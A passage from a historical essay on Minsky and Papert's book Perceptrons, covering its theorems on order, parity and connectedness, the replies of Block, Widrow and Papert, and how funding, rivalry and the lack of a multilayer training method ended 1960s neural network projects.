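Some properties that sound difficult have low orders. A solid figure is convex if no two of its black points have a white point halfway between them, so convexity has order 3 at most. Rectangles aligned with the grid and hollow squares also need only order 3, although comparing the lengths of a square's sides would seem to need four points. The outline of a circle needs at most order 4, since any three points determine a circle and the fourth can be checked against it. Recognising images with exactly M black points takes order 2, because the vote can test whether (m − M)² is 0, where m is the number of black points in the image.

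A perceptron can compute one topological quantity, the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Mycielski describes a theorem in the book, due to Michael Paterson, that a perceptron whose order does not grow with the grid can detect only those topological properties that depend solely on the Euler number. It therefore cannot detect a topological property that distinguishes a solid disc (one piece, no holes) from a ring with a dot beside it (two pieces, one hole), because both have an Euler number of 1.

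A perceptron of low order can still be impractical. On the Mark I's grid, 19,800 pairs of sensors have another sensor exactly halfway between them. Testing for convexity would take one association unit for each of those pairs, but the machine had only 512. Minsky and Papert also warned that the thresholds were so sharp that noise could upset them, and that a slight change in the definition of a pattern could leave a perceptron unable to recognize it.

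Minsky and Papert also proved that joining two properties of order 1 with "and" or "or" can produce a property that no fixed order is enough to detect. Suppose an image is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C. "A has more black points than C" has order 1, and so does "B has more black points than C". But the order needed to detect that both are true grows without limit as the regions get larger. A later paper, *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons*, proves the result again and extends it to any larger number of properties.

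Minsky and Papert argued against the hope that a general-purpose machine with randomly wired tests would learn almost anything. They did not conclude that learning machines were useless, and they expected a perceptron to do well when someone had designed its tests for a task of suitably low order. Their example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights of features that Samuel had chosen.

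### More layers, and the word "sterile"

These limits apply to one layer of trainable weights on top of fixed tests. Minsky and Papert knew in 1967 that a second layer could remove some of them. They discussed a type of machine that the physicist Augusto Gamba had built, in which each partial predicate is itself a threshold unit that can depend on every point. Such a machine can compute parity with about as many units as there are points.

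A small Madaline, the Stanford machine that took a majority vote of Adalines, could do the same. For three points, one Adaline votes yes if at least one point is black, another if at most one is black, and the third if all three are. The majority vote is yes for one or three black points and no for zero or two. A deeper network also works. A chain of 399 copies of the exclusive-or network above, each combining the previous answer with one new point, would compute the parity of 400 sensors with no weight larger than 2, while the single-layer solution with masks needs a weight of about 10¹²⁰.

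A multilayer network can represent parity with few units. Minsky and Papert were still "quite certain" that the deeper geometric properties would be beyond Gamba's machines, and they conjectured that connectedness would require an enormous number of units. But they had no proof, because the notion of order did not seem to apply and they could not extend the averaging argument to the inner weights. They admitted that they did not understand such machines very well.

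The book's best-known remark about multilayer machines, on pages 231 and 232, is also an opinion. Minsky and Papert listed the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and learning theorem, and saw no reason to suppose that these would carry over to machines with multiple layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines. Olazaran reads these qualifications as an insurance policy against later discoveries.

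The judgement was reasonable in 1969, when nobody had a general method for training several layers, a gap Hawkins had named in 1961. Backpropagation made clear in the 1980s that it was wrong. Minsky and Papert had labelled it a guess and invited others to test it, so it is hard to defend O'Toole's (2026) description of it in *Quote Origin* as "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". But readers who took the remark for a theorem were badly misled, and that mistake was easy to make because the remark followed many pages of real proofs.

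### Block and Widrow reply

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970. He admired its "mathematical virtuosity" but objected to its title. *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a page of notes from a Berlin machine learning seminar, quotes him as calling the title "seriously misleading" to a reader who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general. Rosenblatt had used the word for a family of networks. Block thought Rosenblatt's side had treated the simple perceptron as a "temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the "final structure".

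He is right about the name, but Rosenblatt's group had worked mostly on the simple kind, so the theorems did apply to much of the actual research. Minsky and Papert were more generous than they had to be in letting a test be any function of its points, since Rosenblatt's association units could only add up signals and compare the sum with a threshold.

Block also questioned the choice of problems. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots. The cover of the book shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and he found it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt wanted a model of human perception, so Block thought a machine with the same difficulty was, if anything, a better model. This reply is strong if the machine is meant to model the brain, but much weaker if it is meant to find ships in aerial photographs, because an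 engineer would want to know whether a dark shape is one object or two.

Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". He thought the mathematics was good but largely irrelevant, because his own group was working with much more complicated networks. The three-Adaline example supports him. A single Adaline connected straight to the inputs computes only properties of order 1, but a vote of several can compute properties whose order is as high as the number of points. Widrow exaggerated when he said that Minsky and Papert's perceptron couldn't do anything, though, and a network that could represent parity would not have helped him much without a way to train it. His group never found a general rule for training both layers of a Madaline.

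Mycielski, who had no stake in any particular machine, called the book "very interesting and penetrating" and recommended it for seminars. He disagreed with Minsky and Papert's hostility to universal learning mechanisms. He argued that no principle like the laws of thermodynamics prevents a large machine with a simple description from being as intelligent as a person. The theorems give no reason to think otherwise, because they concern only one such mechanism, the perceptron.

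### The authors' defence in 1988

Minsky and Papert answered their critics in a chapter added to the expanded edition of their book in 1988. Papert (1988) also set out the defence in *One AI or Many?*. He wrote that more than half of the original book consisted of "pro-perceptron" findings about what such machines could do. He said that he and Minsky had asked which tasks suit a network, and that the field had read their answer as a verdict on all networks.

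Papert's main example was exclusive-or. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that had revived interest in neural networks, reported a multilayer network that learned it after 2,232 presentations, or 558 passes through the four possible inputs. The perceptron rule can learn ordinary OR in three passes. Papert pointed out that exclusive-or combines two easy tasks, recognizing the input (1, 0) and recognizing (0, 1), and that the combination is much harder to learn than either task alone. The theorem about "and" and "or" had shown that this added difficulty can grow without limit in a perceptron. He thought anyone proposing a new kind of network should have to show that it avoided this problem.

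Parity gets harder to learn as the number of points rises, and the reason doesn't depend on the number of layers. If one point of a random image is hidden, the others reveal nothing about its parity, because the hidden point is as likely to be black as white. A network that uses every point but one therefore does no better than chance, so its performance during training gives little indication that it is close to a solution.

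In the new chapter, according to Papert, he and Minsky suggested that recent work on neural networks might rest "on quicksand", because it used toy problems and nobody had shown that the methods would still work at realistic sizes. The criticism was fair at the time but wrong as a forecast, since researchers later trained multilayer networks with billions of weights, and these generally improved as they grew. In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of the book, Bottou (2017) thought that Minsky and Papert had understood something missing from the research of the 1960s and 1980s, and probably from deep learning too.

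In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky still argued that networks without internal loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture, and he blamed a "false rumor" for the belief that a new training method had overcome the problem. Taken literally, his claim about counting goes further than anything he and Papert proved. For images of any fixed size, a multilayer network without loops can be built to compute any property, including the number of objects. It is harder to determine how many units and layers such a network needs as the images get larger, and the theorems about order do not settle that.

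## Did the book end neural network research?

By the time *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, two of the three large American neural network groups, at SRI and Stanford, had already moved to other work, and only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons. The book's arguments could have influenced the SRI and Stanford groups to leave only if they had heard them years before it was published. That is possible, because Minsky had been attacking perceptrons in public since the late 1950s.

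### How the three projects ended

SRI ran out of money for Minos in 1966, but the group had begun to lose confidence before then. Nils Nilsson, one of its leading members, told Olazaran that the group decided in about 1965 or 1966 that it had taken neural networks nearly as far as it could. Rosen said it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". Meanwhile, symbolic researchers had started to work on vision, which SRI was also working on. In 1963 Larry Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described a program that turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored facts about geometric shapes. The program strongly impressed researchers at SRI, especially Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who specialised in pattern recognition.

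The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosen recalled that the group took three or four months to choose the robot Shakey as its next project, and another year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for it. Hart said the Shakey programme started in 1966. If both memories are right, the group was looking for a new subject by about 1964, five years before the book was published.

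Widrow left neural network research because the learning rule he and Hoff had invented was working better in adaptive filters. An adaptive filter is a circuit that keeps adjusting itself to remove the unwanted part of a signal, and a single Adaline without its threshold makes a good one. Widrow's group used the idea to build antennas that became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, engineers used adaptive filters to cancel echoes on long-distance calls and to send more data down a telephone line. Widrow told Olazaran that the choice was easy because one thing worked and the other frustrated him.

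He dated the turning point to Hoff's departure for Intel in "about 1965 or 1966". Intel was founded in 1968, so either the date or the destination is wrong. But Widrow and his colleagues published their work on adaptive antennas in 1967, which is firmer evidence that the change of direction came before the book.

Rosenblatt continued his neural network research. His last large machine was Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a Saki short story. According to Liu, it was a speech recogniser with four layers of units and 12,000 weights stored in magnetic cores, and Rosenblatt's group worked on it from 1961 to 1967. Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, remembered a grander plan in which Tobermory would see, hear and speak. If a mouse ran across the room, the machine would combine the white shape, the long tail and the squeak, and say that it was a mouse. Former colleagues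 told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was still working on Tobermory in his final years. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Of the three projects, only Rosenblatt's was still active when the book appeared, so it was the only one the book could have damaged. But according to Denicoff of ONR, Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" then. Olazaran could find out very little about how Rosenblatt reacted to the book.

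### Training more than one layer

All three groups were stuck on the same problem, which was how to train a network with inner units. Hawkins had pointed out in 1961 that the share of possible yes-or-no functions a single threshold unit can compute shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. The unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs (about 3 percent), and about 0.002 percent of the functions of five. A network with enough inner units can compute all of them. But when such a network gives a wrong answer, the trainer can tell that the output is wrong but not which inner units should have behaved differently.

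Rosenblatt wired the inner units at random, so it was a matter of chance whether enough of them would respond to something useful. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an influential survey of the field, Minsky objected that this method was extremely unlikely to find good features for abstract patterns. Rosenblatt conceded much of this in his own book, where he wrote that perceptrons for complex scenes would have to be excessively large.

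Widrow tried to train both layers. His 1962 procedure corrected the first layer first, changing as few Adalines as possible, and turned to the second layer only if no combination of changes in the first gave the right answer. It succeeded in small experiments, with three Adalines in the first layer and one in the second, but he had no guarantee that it would work in general, and he failed to train larger networks. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this was probably why he stopped working on neural networks. At SRI, Nilsson remembered Rosen sitting in his office with pads of squared paper, simulating by hand one scheme after another, none of which seemed to work.

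Rosenblatt's book describes a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" that started from the error at the response unit and passed corrections back toward the earlier connections. Despite its similar name to the method that later succeeded, it did not measure how much each connection had contributed to the error, and chance helped decide which ones changed. Liu describes another four-layer network from the same book in which the inner weights grew when the units they joined fired together and otherwise faded, whether or not the final answer was right. He judged that such schemes were fiddly and needed new settings for every problem.

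Rosenblatt seems to have underestimated the difficulty of training the connections before the last layer, the problem that stopped the field. He ended his book with a list of fifteen open problems and classed the first twelve as "mopping-up" operations, including the fourth, which was to find an efficient way to train these connections. The two problems he found most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract or topological relations. He had identified one of Minsky and Papert's main topics seven years before their book.

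### Why hard thresholds got in the way

Each inner unit in these machines was either on or off. Suppose an inner unit has a weighted sum of 0.8 and a threshold of 1, so it is off, and the network's answer is wrong because the unit should be on. Raising one of its weights until the sum is 0.9 brings the sum closer to the threshold. But the unit stays off and the network gives the same wrong answer, so the trainer cannot tell that the change helped.

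In the 1980s researchers replaced the on-off switch with a smooth curve, such as

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum − threshold))

The same change in the sum now raises the unit's output from 0.450 to 0.475, and the final error changes a little as well. If the output unit simply adds up its inputs, calculus gives the direction and relative size of the correction to an inner weight:

correction ∝ (target − output) × (weight from the inner unit to the output) × (slope of the inner unit's curve) × (input to the inner unit)

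One pass backward through the network gives this product for every inner weight. With a hard threshold, the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the formula never changes a weight. The Adaline rule avoided this problem by measuring the error before applying the threshold. That works only if the trainer already knows the unit's correct output, which nobody knows in advance for an inner unit.

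Widrow later said that backpropagation could not have worked with his units because their thresholds were too sharp, and that his group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like it. Yet most of the necessary ideas already existed. Liu points out that Rosenblatt's book considered units with continuous outputs, and that Widrow and Hoff were already reducing a squared error step by step in a single layer. None of the three groups combined these two ideas.

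### Analogue machines against digital computers

The hardware was becoming obsolete too. In a talk on rereading the book, Bottou stresses that the perceptron was a machine and not an algorithm. It competed with other machines. The Mark I, the Madaline and Minos were largely analogue devices. By about 1965, according to a history of computing that Olazaran cites, most customers preferred digital computers because their speed, memory and programming had improved. Liu writes that by the time Tobermory was complete, a digital computer could simulate a perceptron faster than a purpose-built machine could run it.

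This did not force anyone to stop, since researchers could simulate a network on a digital computer, as Rosenblatt had done in 1958. But it weakened the case for the large special-purpose machines that Rosenblatt wanted to build. Yovits, his former programme manager at ONR, later thought that a big perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the time. Researchers also had to compete for computer time, and Olazaran suggests that few people thought simulating a parallel network one step at a time was a good use of an expensive computer.

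### Criticism before publication

The printed book came too late to cause the first two departures, but its arguments could have contributed to them. Minsky and Rosenblatt argued on conference platforms in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and many people in computing remembered those quarrels as entertaining. In his 1961 survey, eight years before the book, Minsky described the connectedness problem when he wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky started on the proofs, some of which took years.

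Duda told Olazaran that Minsky had also consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew Minos well. Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had quite a strong influence on SRI's change of direction, and reports that the early researchers he interviewed confirmed that the criticism had had an effect by the middle of the decade.

That seems plausible for SRI, but the people who made the decision gave other reasons first. Rosen and Nilsson cited the money running out and their failure to train a second layer, which Rosen called the "most critical" problem. They knew about that problem independently of Minsky. There is even less sign that the book influenced Widrow, since he considered it irrelevant to his networks.

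Liu goes further and describes a field that was already short of people, money and workable ideas. An SRI researcher told Nilsson at his job interview in 1961 that neural network research was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Michael Arbib, who worked on brain models during these years, did not believe that the book had ended neural network research, because he thought computer science departments had already shifted toward symbolic methods when it came out. Liu also lists the deaths in 1969 of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had published the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. Neither was running one of the perceptron projects, so their deaths add little to the case, and the departures from SRI and Stanford are much better evidence.

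### Minsky's claim to have stopped the papers

The best-known testimony to the book's effect comes from Minsky, who told the physicist and writer Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He said that he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and proved all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for students to do. As a result, he said, no other significant paper on the subject appeared for ten years.

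Minsky gave no source for the number. In the book, he and Papert had written of "perhaps as many as a hundred groups, large and small" experimenting with Rosenblatt's model. For a hundred groups to produce 3,000 papers between 1958 and 1969, they would have had to average 30 each, or nearly three a year, including the small groups and those that soon gave up. That is possible, but it is a lot for a field whose three best-known American projects were struggling by 1965. When Olazaran interviewed him, Minsky spoke of "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s, at least ten times the book's estimate. Both of these larger figures look like round numbers he used in speaking, not counts.

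Minsky also contradicted himself about the timing. He told Olazaran that people were getting worried by 1965 because the machines "didn't seem to be going anywhere". He also said that "the perceptron project was really dead" when SRI hired Raphael, which, if true, means the book could not have ended it.

The two statements can be reconciled if the 1981 claim is about theory. Minsky's explanation to Bernstein, that no easy conjectures were left, makes sense for theorems about simple perceptrons. It does not apply to multilayer networks, because the book proved very little about them and left students a great deal to do. So the book may well have ended a line of mathematical papers, as Minsky said, without ending the attempt to build learning machines.

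### Could computers of the 1960s have trained useful networks?

If the lack of a training method was the main obstacle, discovering backpropagation earlier might have saved the field, but only if researchers had enough computing power to use it. The method takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example: a multiplication and an addition to compute the answer, two more to pass the error back, and two more to change the weight.

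The table gives rough training times on two digital computers. The IBM 704, which Rosenblatt used for his 1958 demonstration, could do at most about 12,000 such operations per second. The CDC 6600, the world's fastest computer when it appeared in 1964, could do about a million.

| Task | Operations | IBM 704 | CDC 6600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: up to 10 weights, 2,232 examples shown | 130,000 | 11 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
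| A network with 20,000 weights, 200,000 examples shown | 24 billion | 23 days | 7 hours |
| TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s | 20 trillion | 53 years | 8 months |

The network in the middle row is about the size of NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text in the 1980s. By this arithmetic, a group with access to the best computer of 1965 could have trained a similar network overnight.

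In practice it would have been much harder. A CDC 6600 cost millions of dollars, far more than a typical ONR grant, and few existed. Finding a network that works usually takes many runs, most of which fail. Training also needs thousands of computer-readable examples, but SRI's early test of Minos had used 75 slides.

In theory, a special-purpose machine would have been faster. If 10,000 magnetic-core weights could each take part in 10,000 operations per second, the machine would do 100 million operations per second and could train TD-Gammon in a little over two days. But that speed would have required arithmetic circuits at every weight, and electronic components were still expensive. A digital computer saves money by reusing one small arithmetic unit. A network of this kind uses every weight for every answer, so it needs either many circuits or a lot of time. For a practical job such as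 reading printed characters, a conventional program with hand-designed features would probably have been cheaper.

Minsky told Olazaran that he had not considered backpropagation practical, and that the computers of 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for it. Liu largely agrees. He calls the lack of backpropagation a personal tragedy for Widrow and Rosenblatt but hardly one for neural networks, since the two men could have made little with it in the 1970s. He also thinks Hoff was right to leave and develop the microprocessor.

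They are probably right about products, but the first two rows of the table suggest that they are too pessimistic about research. Training a smooth multilayer network to learn exclusive-or would have taken seconds of computer time. It would have shown Rosen and Widrow that two layers could learn together, the result both had spent years looking for. Minsky and Papert could also have tested their guess about multilayer machines against that network. It is still unclear whether ONR or ARPA would have paid for the next step.

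### Newcomers after 1969

The book could do more harm among people who had not yet chosen a field. It offered proofs by two well-known researchers at a time when neural network researchers had no comparable success. Block could only answer that multilayer perceptrons might be rich in possibilities "once the mathematical tools become available". Many readers thought the theorems discredited every kind of neural network, which Papert later blamed on the AI community's taste for universal judgements.

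Stephen Grossberg, who developed neural network models as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, complained of Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility". He said everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years could attest to the dampening effect. By 1976, Newell and Simon were citing the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. A few researchers besides Grossberg kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly outside AI.

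This evidence supports the claim that the book helped keep people out of a field others had already left, which is narrower than the usual story. Even that effect is hard to separate from the technical failure. A student who looked at neural networks in 1972 would have found the theorems discouraging, but would also have found no good way to train a second layer. Widrow had given up because of that problem, independently of the book.

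## What part did rivalry and control of money play?

Minsky, the perceptron's most persistent critic, had known Rosenblatt since they were teenagers at the Bronx High School of Science. Minsky entered the school in 1941 and later told Bernstein that Rosenblatt had been one of his classmates. Olazaran suggests that their rivalry may go back to those years, but this is a guess, since Minsky did not mention any quarrel at school when he told Bernstein this.

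Minsky had also started out in neural networks. He built a small learning machine of artificial neurons in 1951, and the National Research Council gives the title of his 1954 dissertation as "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem". By the time Rosenblatt became famous, Minsky had moved on to symbolic methods. Rosen of SRI thought this explained his hostility. He told Olazaran that Minsky was "very upset about a field he had abandoned due to little success", in which "an upstart" was now getting the fame. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, thought the perceptron perhaps irritated Minsky because it resembled an approach that had intrigued and frustrated him. Both were guessing at his motives, and Rosen used the word "surmise". Rosen's own project had also been one of Minsky's targets.

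The evidence for the quarrels themselves is much better. Many people saw Minsky and Rosenblatt argue at conferences, and Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that the perceptron had divided scientists since 1957. He recommended Minsky's survey of the previous year as an "entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition". One scientist, whom McCorduck does not name, called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Leon Harmon, who had worked on John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, was still angry years later that he had found a perceptron displayed beside it at the Smithsonian. But W. W. Bledsoe of the University of Texas said that Rosenblatt had charmed at least as many people as he had irritated, and counted himself among those charmed.

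Yovits, Rosenblatt's programme manager at ONR, told Olazaran that many people at MIT disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to support him. He said they thought ONR was not scientific enough and used the wrong criteria to choose which projects to fund.

### What Papert admitted

Papert wrote openly about the rivalry and the money in his 1988 essay, which retold the history as a version of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one building models of the mind from computer programs and the other from neural networks, lived happily until "Lord DARPA" arrived in the early 1960s with the largest coffers in the kingdom. (The agency was called ARPA until the early 1970s.) The first sister grew jealous and sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the second. They brought back a heart as proof, but it was a pig's.

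Papert made fun of the story that neural network researchers told about him, but he conceded that there was "some hostility" in the energy behind the book. He wrote that he and Minsky were also driven by seeing money and effort "being dissipated" on practical uses of neural networks that he still considered misguided.

Minsky gave Olazaran a similar account. Neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", he said, so he and Papert tried to work out what such machines could do. In the book they confessed to a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about them. Bernstein wrote that they had set out "to kill the perceptron", or at least to establish its limits, and that Minsky saw this as a social service to AI. The word "kill" is Bernstein's, though accounts of the affair often attribute it to Minsky.

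This is good evidence of a motive, since two researchers in a laboratory funded by ARPA thought that other people's grants were being wasted. But it does not show that any funder moved a grant because of them. Papert also said that most of their motivation lay elsewhere. He wrote that the Wright brothers' short hop on a beach still counted as a flight, but a little intelligence looks like stupidity, so AI researchers had trouble telling a first step from a dead end. He and Minsky had therefore asked which tasks suit a network. This motive explains the form of the book better than the dispute over grants does, because people trying to stop a rival's funding would have had little reason to spend years on some of the proofs.

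Papert thought that the field had read *Perceptrons* too broadly because of a habit he called universalism, the search for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence. Sponsors encouraged this habit because researchers who claimed a general mechanism were promising more than the immediate product. In such a culture, he wrote, "being understood can be a fate as bad as death", because knowing what a machine can do implies too much about its limits.

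Olazaran finds the timing of this defence suspicious. By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Minsky and Papert had good reason to distance themselves from the earlier rejection. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had claimed credit for stopping the papers.

The defence holds for the theorems but not for all of the book's other claims. Minsky and Papert wrote that they feared a "holistic" misconception would "haunt" engineering and AI, which is a much wider target than machines with one trainable layer. They also guessed that multilayer machines would be "sterile". Readers who saw the book as an attack on the whole approach were right about its intention but wrong to think that Minsky and Papert had proved their case.

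### Rosenblatt's grants and ARPA's

ONR typically gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. By one estimate, ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. That estimate is third-hand, since Olazaran took it from Fleck, who took it from a report by J. M. Brady. But the National Research Council also concludes that ARPA provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. It quotes Newell, who recalled in 1984 that nothing like ARPA's effort had been "in our wildest imaginings".

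Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA because his work lacked a large pay-off in "world problem solving". Denicoff thought of it as traditional science. This can't be the whole reason, because ARPA was paying for AI at MIT with few specific objectives attached. But Licklider could at least describe AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, as he did in 1964. Rosenblatt insisted that the perceptron was a model of the brain, which was harder to present as a military need. His subject alone did not rule him out, since the National Research Council lists pattern recognition among the topics that Licklider and his immediate successors supported.

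ARPA also preferred large teams at a few universities, and Cornell was not one of them. Rosenblatt spent part of the later 1960s on his memory experiments with rats and on a method for detecting planets around other stars. Other groups were easier choices for an ARPA manager who wanted a large team working on one programme.

Rosenblatt also had no security clearance. Yovits told Olazaran that the military never cleared him because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. Rosenblatt was a student at Cornell at the time, according to the dates in Nagy (2011). Yovits added that ONR had worked with him anyway, so the lack of clearance did not keep him from getting Navy money. It may have counted against him at ARPA, but this is speculation.

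Rosenblatt's funding then shrank. At the tribute after Rosenblatt's death, O'Brien, the head of Cornell's biology division, recalled grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment", which restricted Pentagon research money to work of direct military relevance. Within a few years, O'Brien said, the money "melted like summer snow", and in his last months Rosenblatt had very little left.

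O'Brien and Denicoff were probably describing two different events. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out in 1969. O'Brien was describing how Rosenblatt lost his existing grants around 1970. Both accounts can be true, because Olazaran reports that ONR kept funding Rosenblatt's small projects, such as the memory research, after it had declined to fund large perceptrons. If O'Brien was right, Rosenblatt lost his remaining grants because of a rule that applied to all Pentagon research and had nothing to do with Minsky.

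### Computers and anthologies

ARPA's money also paid for computers. According to Fleck, whom Olazaran quotes, computing facilities cost so much that ARPA's preference for a few centres "effectively barred other groups from competing". SRI did not get a computer for simulations until 1964, late in the Minos project. This may be why Rosen tested training schemes by hand on squared paper. With a computer, his group could have tried many more while it still had the money and the interest.

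The shortage mattered less for Rosenblatt, who had simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 as early as 1958. O'Brien remembered that Rosenblatt was still running simulations in his final years, alongside the hardware that filled a large room at Cornell.

Symbolic researchers also strongly influenced what newcomers read. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important collection of early AI papers, and left neural networks out. They were open about their bias, writing that the symbolic approach had made "tangible progress" while progress on the other side was "barely discernible". They did accept two papers on pattern recognition, a neighbouring subject. Fleck found that the organisers of the field's main conference decided in 1973 to stop taking papers on pattern recognition as well. A student who learned AI from these sources would have had little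 chance to judge neural networks independently.

### Grossberg and DARPA look back

Grossberg, who taught at MIT at the same time as Minsky and Papert, gave the harshest account of their conduct. Olazaran quotes his 1989 charge that they had studied only Rosenblatt's line of research and then "actively promulgated sweeping conclusions" about the whole field. Grossberg also complained of hostility toward his own discoveries.

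Grossberg was in a good position to know how Minsky and Papert treated him, but he was also a rival with a grievance. In the passage Olazaran quotes, he describes a climate of opinion and does not accuse them of blocking a particular grant or appointment. A hostile climate can still do harm, particularly at the university with the largest AI group in the country. But we cannot tell from his testimony how much money or how many students neural network research lost because of it.

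DARPA later seemed to confirm the story. In 1987 it commissioned a review to help it decide whether to support neural networks, and the result was MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). According to a passage Olazaran quotes from the study's 1988 text, Minsky and Papert pointed out that the perceptron could not solve exclusive-or, "whereupon" DARPA largely abandoned neural networks for the "apparently more promising realm of symbolic processing".

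DARPA's managers did not write this apparent admission by the funder alone. Widrow directed the study and Grossberg was one of its technical consultants, so two veterans of the losing side contributed to it. However, MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists three former DARPA directors on the steering committee, which reviewed the work from time to time. They could have objected if they had thought the passage was wrong.

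The chronology is a bigger problem. SRI had given up Minos three years before the book appeared, and ARPA was already building up the symbolic laboratories in the early 1960s. It also isn't clear what neural network research ARPA could have abandoned, because Rosenblatt never had ARPA money, and ONR and the Army had paid for Minos. The passage is good evidence that the agency preferred symbolic AI, which nobody disputes, but weak evidence that the book caused the preference.

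### Olazaran's theory of how the dispute closed

Olazaran offers a more general explanation, based on the sociology of science. The sociologist Harry Collins had argued that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so a controversy could in principle go on forever. In practice people stop arguing, which Collins called closure. Bruno Latour, another sociologist, had argued that a side wins by collecting allies, including money and machines, until its opponents lack the resources to answer. Olazaran concludes that a historian cannot explain the end of a controversy by saying that the winners were right, because who was right was what the two sides disagreed about at the time.

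He then applies this to perceptrons. Readers could see perceptrons' difficulty with connectedness as a defect or, like Block, as a trait they share with humans. Neither side had a proof about multilayer machines, and Block answered Minsky and Papert's guess with his own, that the possibilities were "still mostly unexplored". What was known in 1970 didn't settle which guess was better.

In Olazaran's view, Minsky and Papert's guess prevailed because few researchers were left to dispute it. Widrow was busy with filters and antennas. The SRI group had allied itself with Minsky's side and depended on ARPA funding for Shakey. That left Rosenblatt and a few colleagues, who had no large grant and would have needed years of work to match the mathematics in the book. Block's review remained their official reply. Minsky and Papert's side had ARPA's support, three strong laboratories and the digital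 computer.

After the debate ended, people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown further progress in neural networks to be impossible. In a 1996 article, Olazaran calls this belief the "official history" and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, whose researchers needed to justify their share of the money and their authority. Newell and Simon, for example, argued in 1976 that symbolic AI had no specific competitors, but this was partly because hardly anyone was funding alternatives.

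The idea of an official history comes from the sociologist Trevor Pinch. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) explains his distinction between two ways of discussing a disputed result. People who still work on the problem treat the result as open and check what it covers, while people who have moved on treat it as settled and repeat a short version of it to explain why they moved on. The second group has little reason to reread the proof, so the short version can come to differ greatly from it.

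Simplified accounts of the *Perceptrons* critique still circulate. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* credits Minsky with demonstrating the limits of perceptrons "even at their most complex", although the theorems cover only one layer of trainable weights. Even Triple Ampersand, which criticises the official history, repeats the claim that *Perceptrons* led to "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research", but research on symbolic AI continued throughout that time.

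### Would more money have been enough?

Olazaran explains well how people came to reject all neural networks because of a result about one kind. The theorems did not justify that conclusion, but the prestige and money of symbolic AI made it easy to accept. His theory works less well as an explanation of why the neural network projects failed, because nobody knew how to train more than one layer, and no number of allies could solve that technical problem. An expert quoted in Discover calls this problem the main reason neural networks fell out of favour in the 1960s.

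Olazaran compares the training problem to a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. The historian Thomas Hughes had earlier applied the term to technology. Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert helped to "construct" this weak point by concentrating on it. They did make the problem better known, but all three neural network groups had run into it on their own and would have been stuck even if Minsky and Papert had never written about perceptrons.

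The late 1980s provide a rough test of the theory. When Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in 1988, they were at least as eminent as before, and the symbolic AI establishment was much larger than in 1969. Yet this time neural network research continued. The most obvious difference is that researchers now had backpropagation, which Olazaran himself considers very important in reopening the controversy. The test is imperfect because neural networks had also gained allies by then, including physicists and designers of parallel computers. But these allies would probably not have stayed long with a method that could not learn exclusive-or.

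Denicoff, who had watched many research programmes from inside ONR, thought it "too easy an answer" to say that a larger grant would have brought Rosenblatt greater progress. His theory was that any programme makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in its first few years, and that further progress is slow and difficult. He had often heard researchers say that they needed just one more year, or "just one more million dollars".

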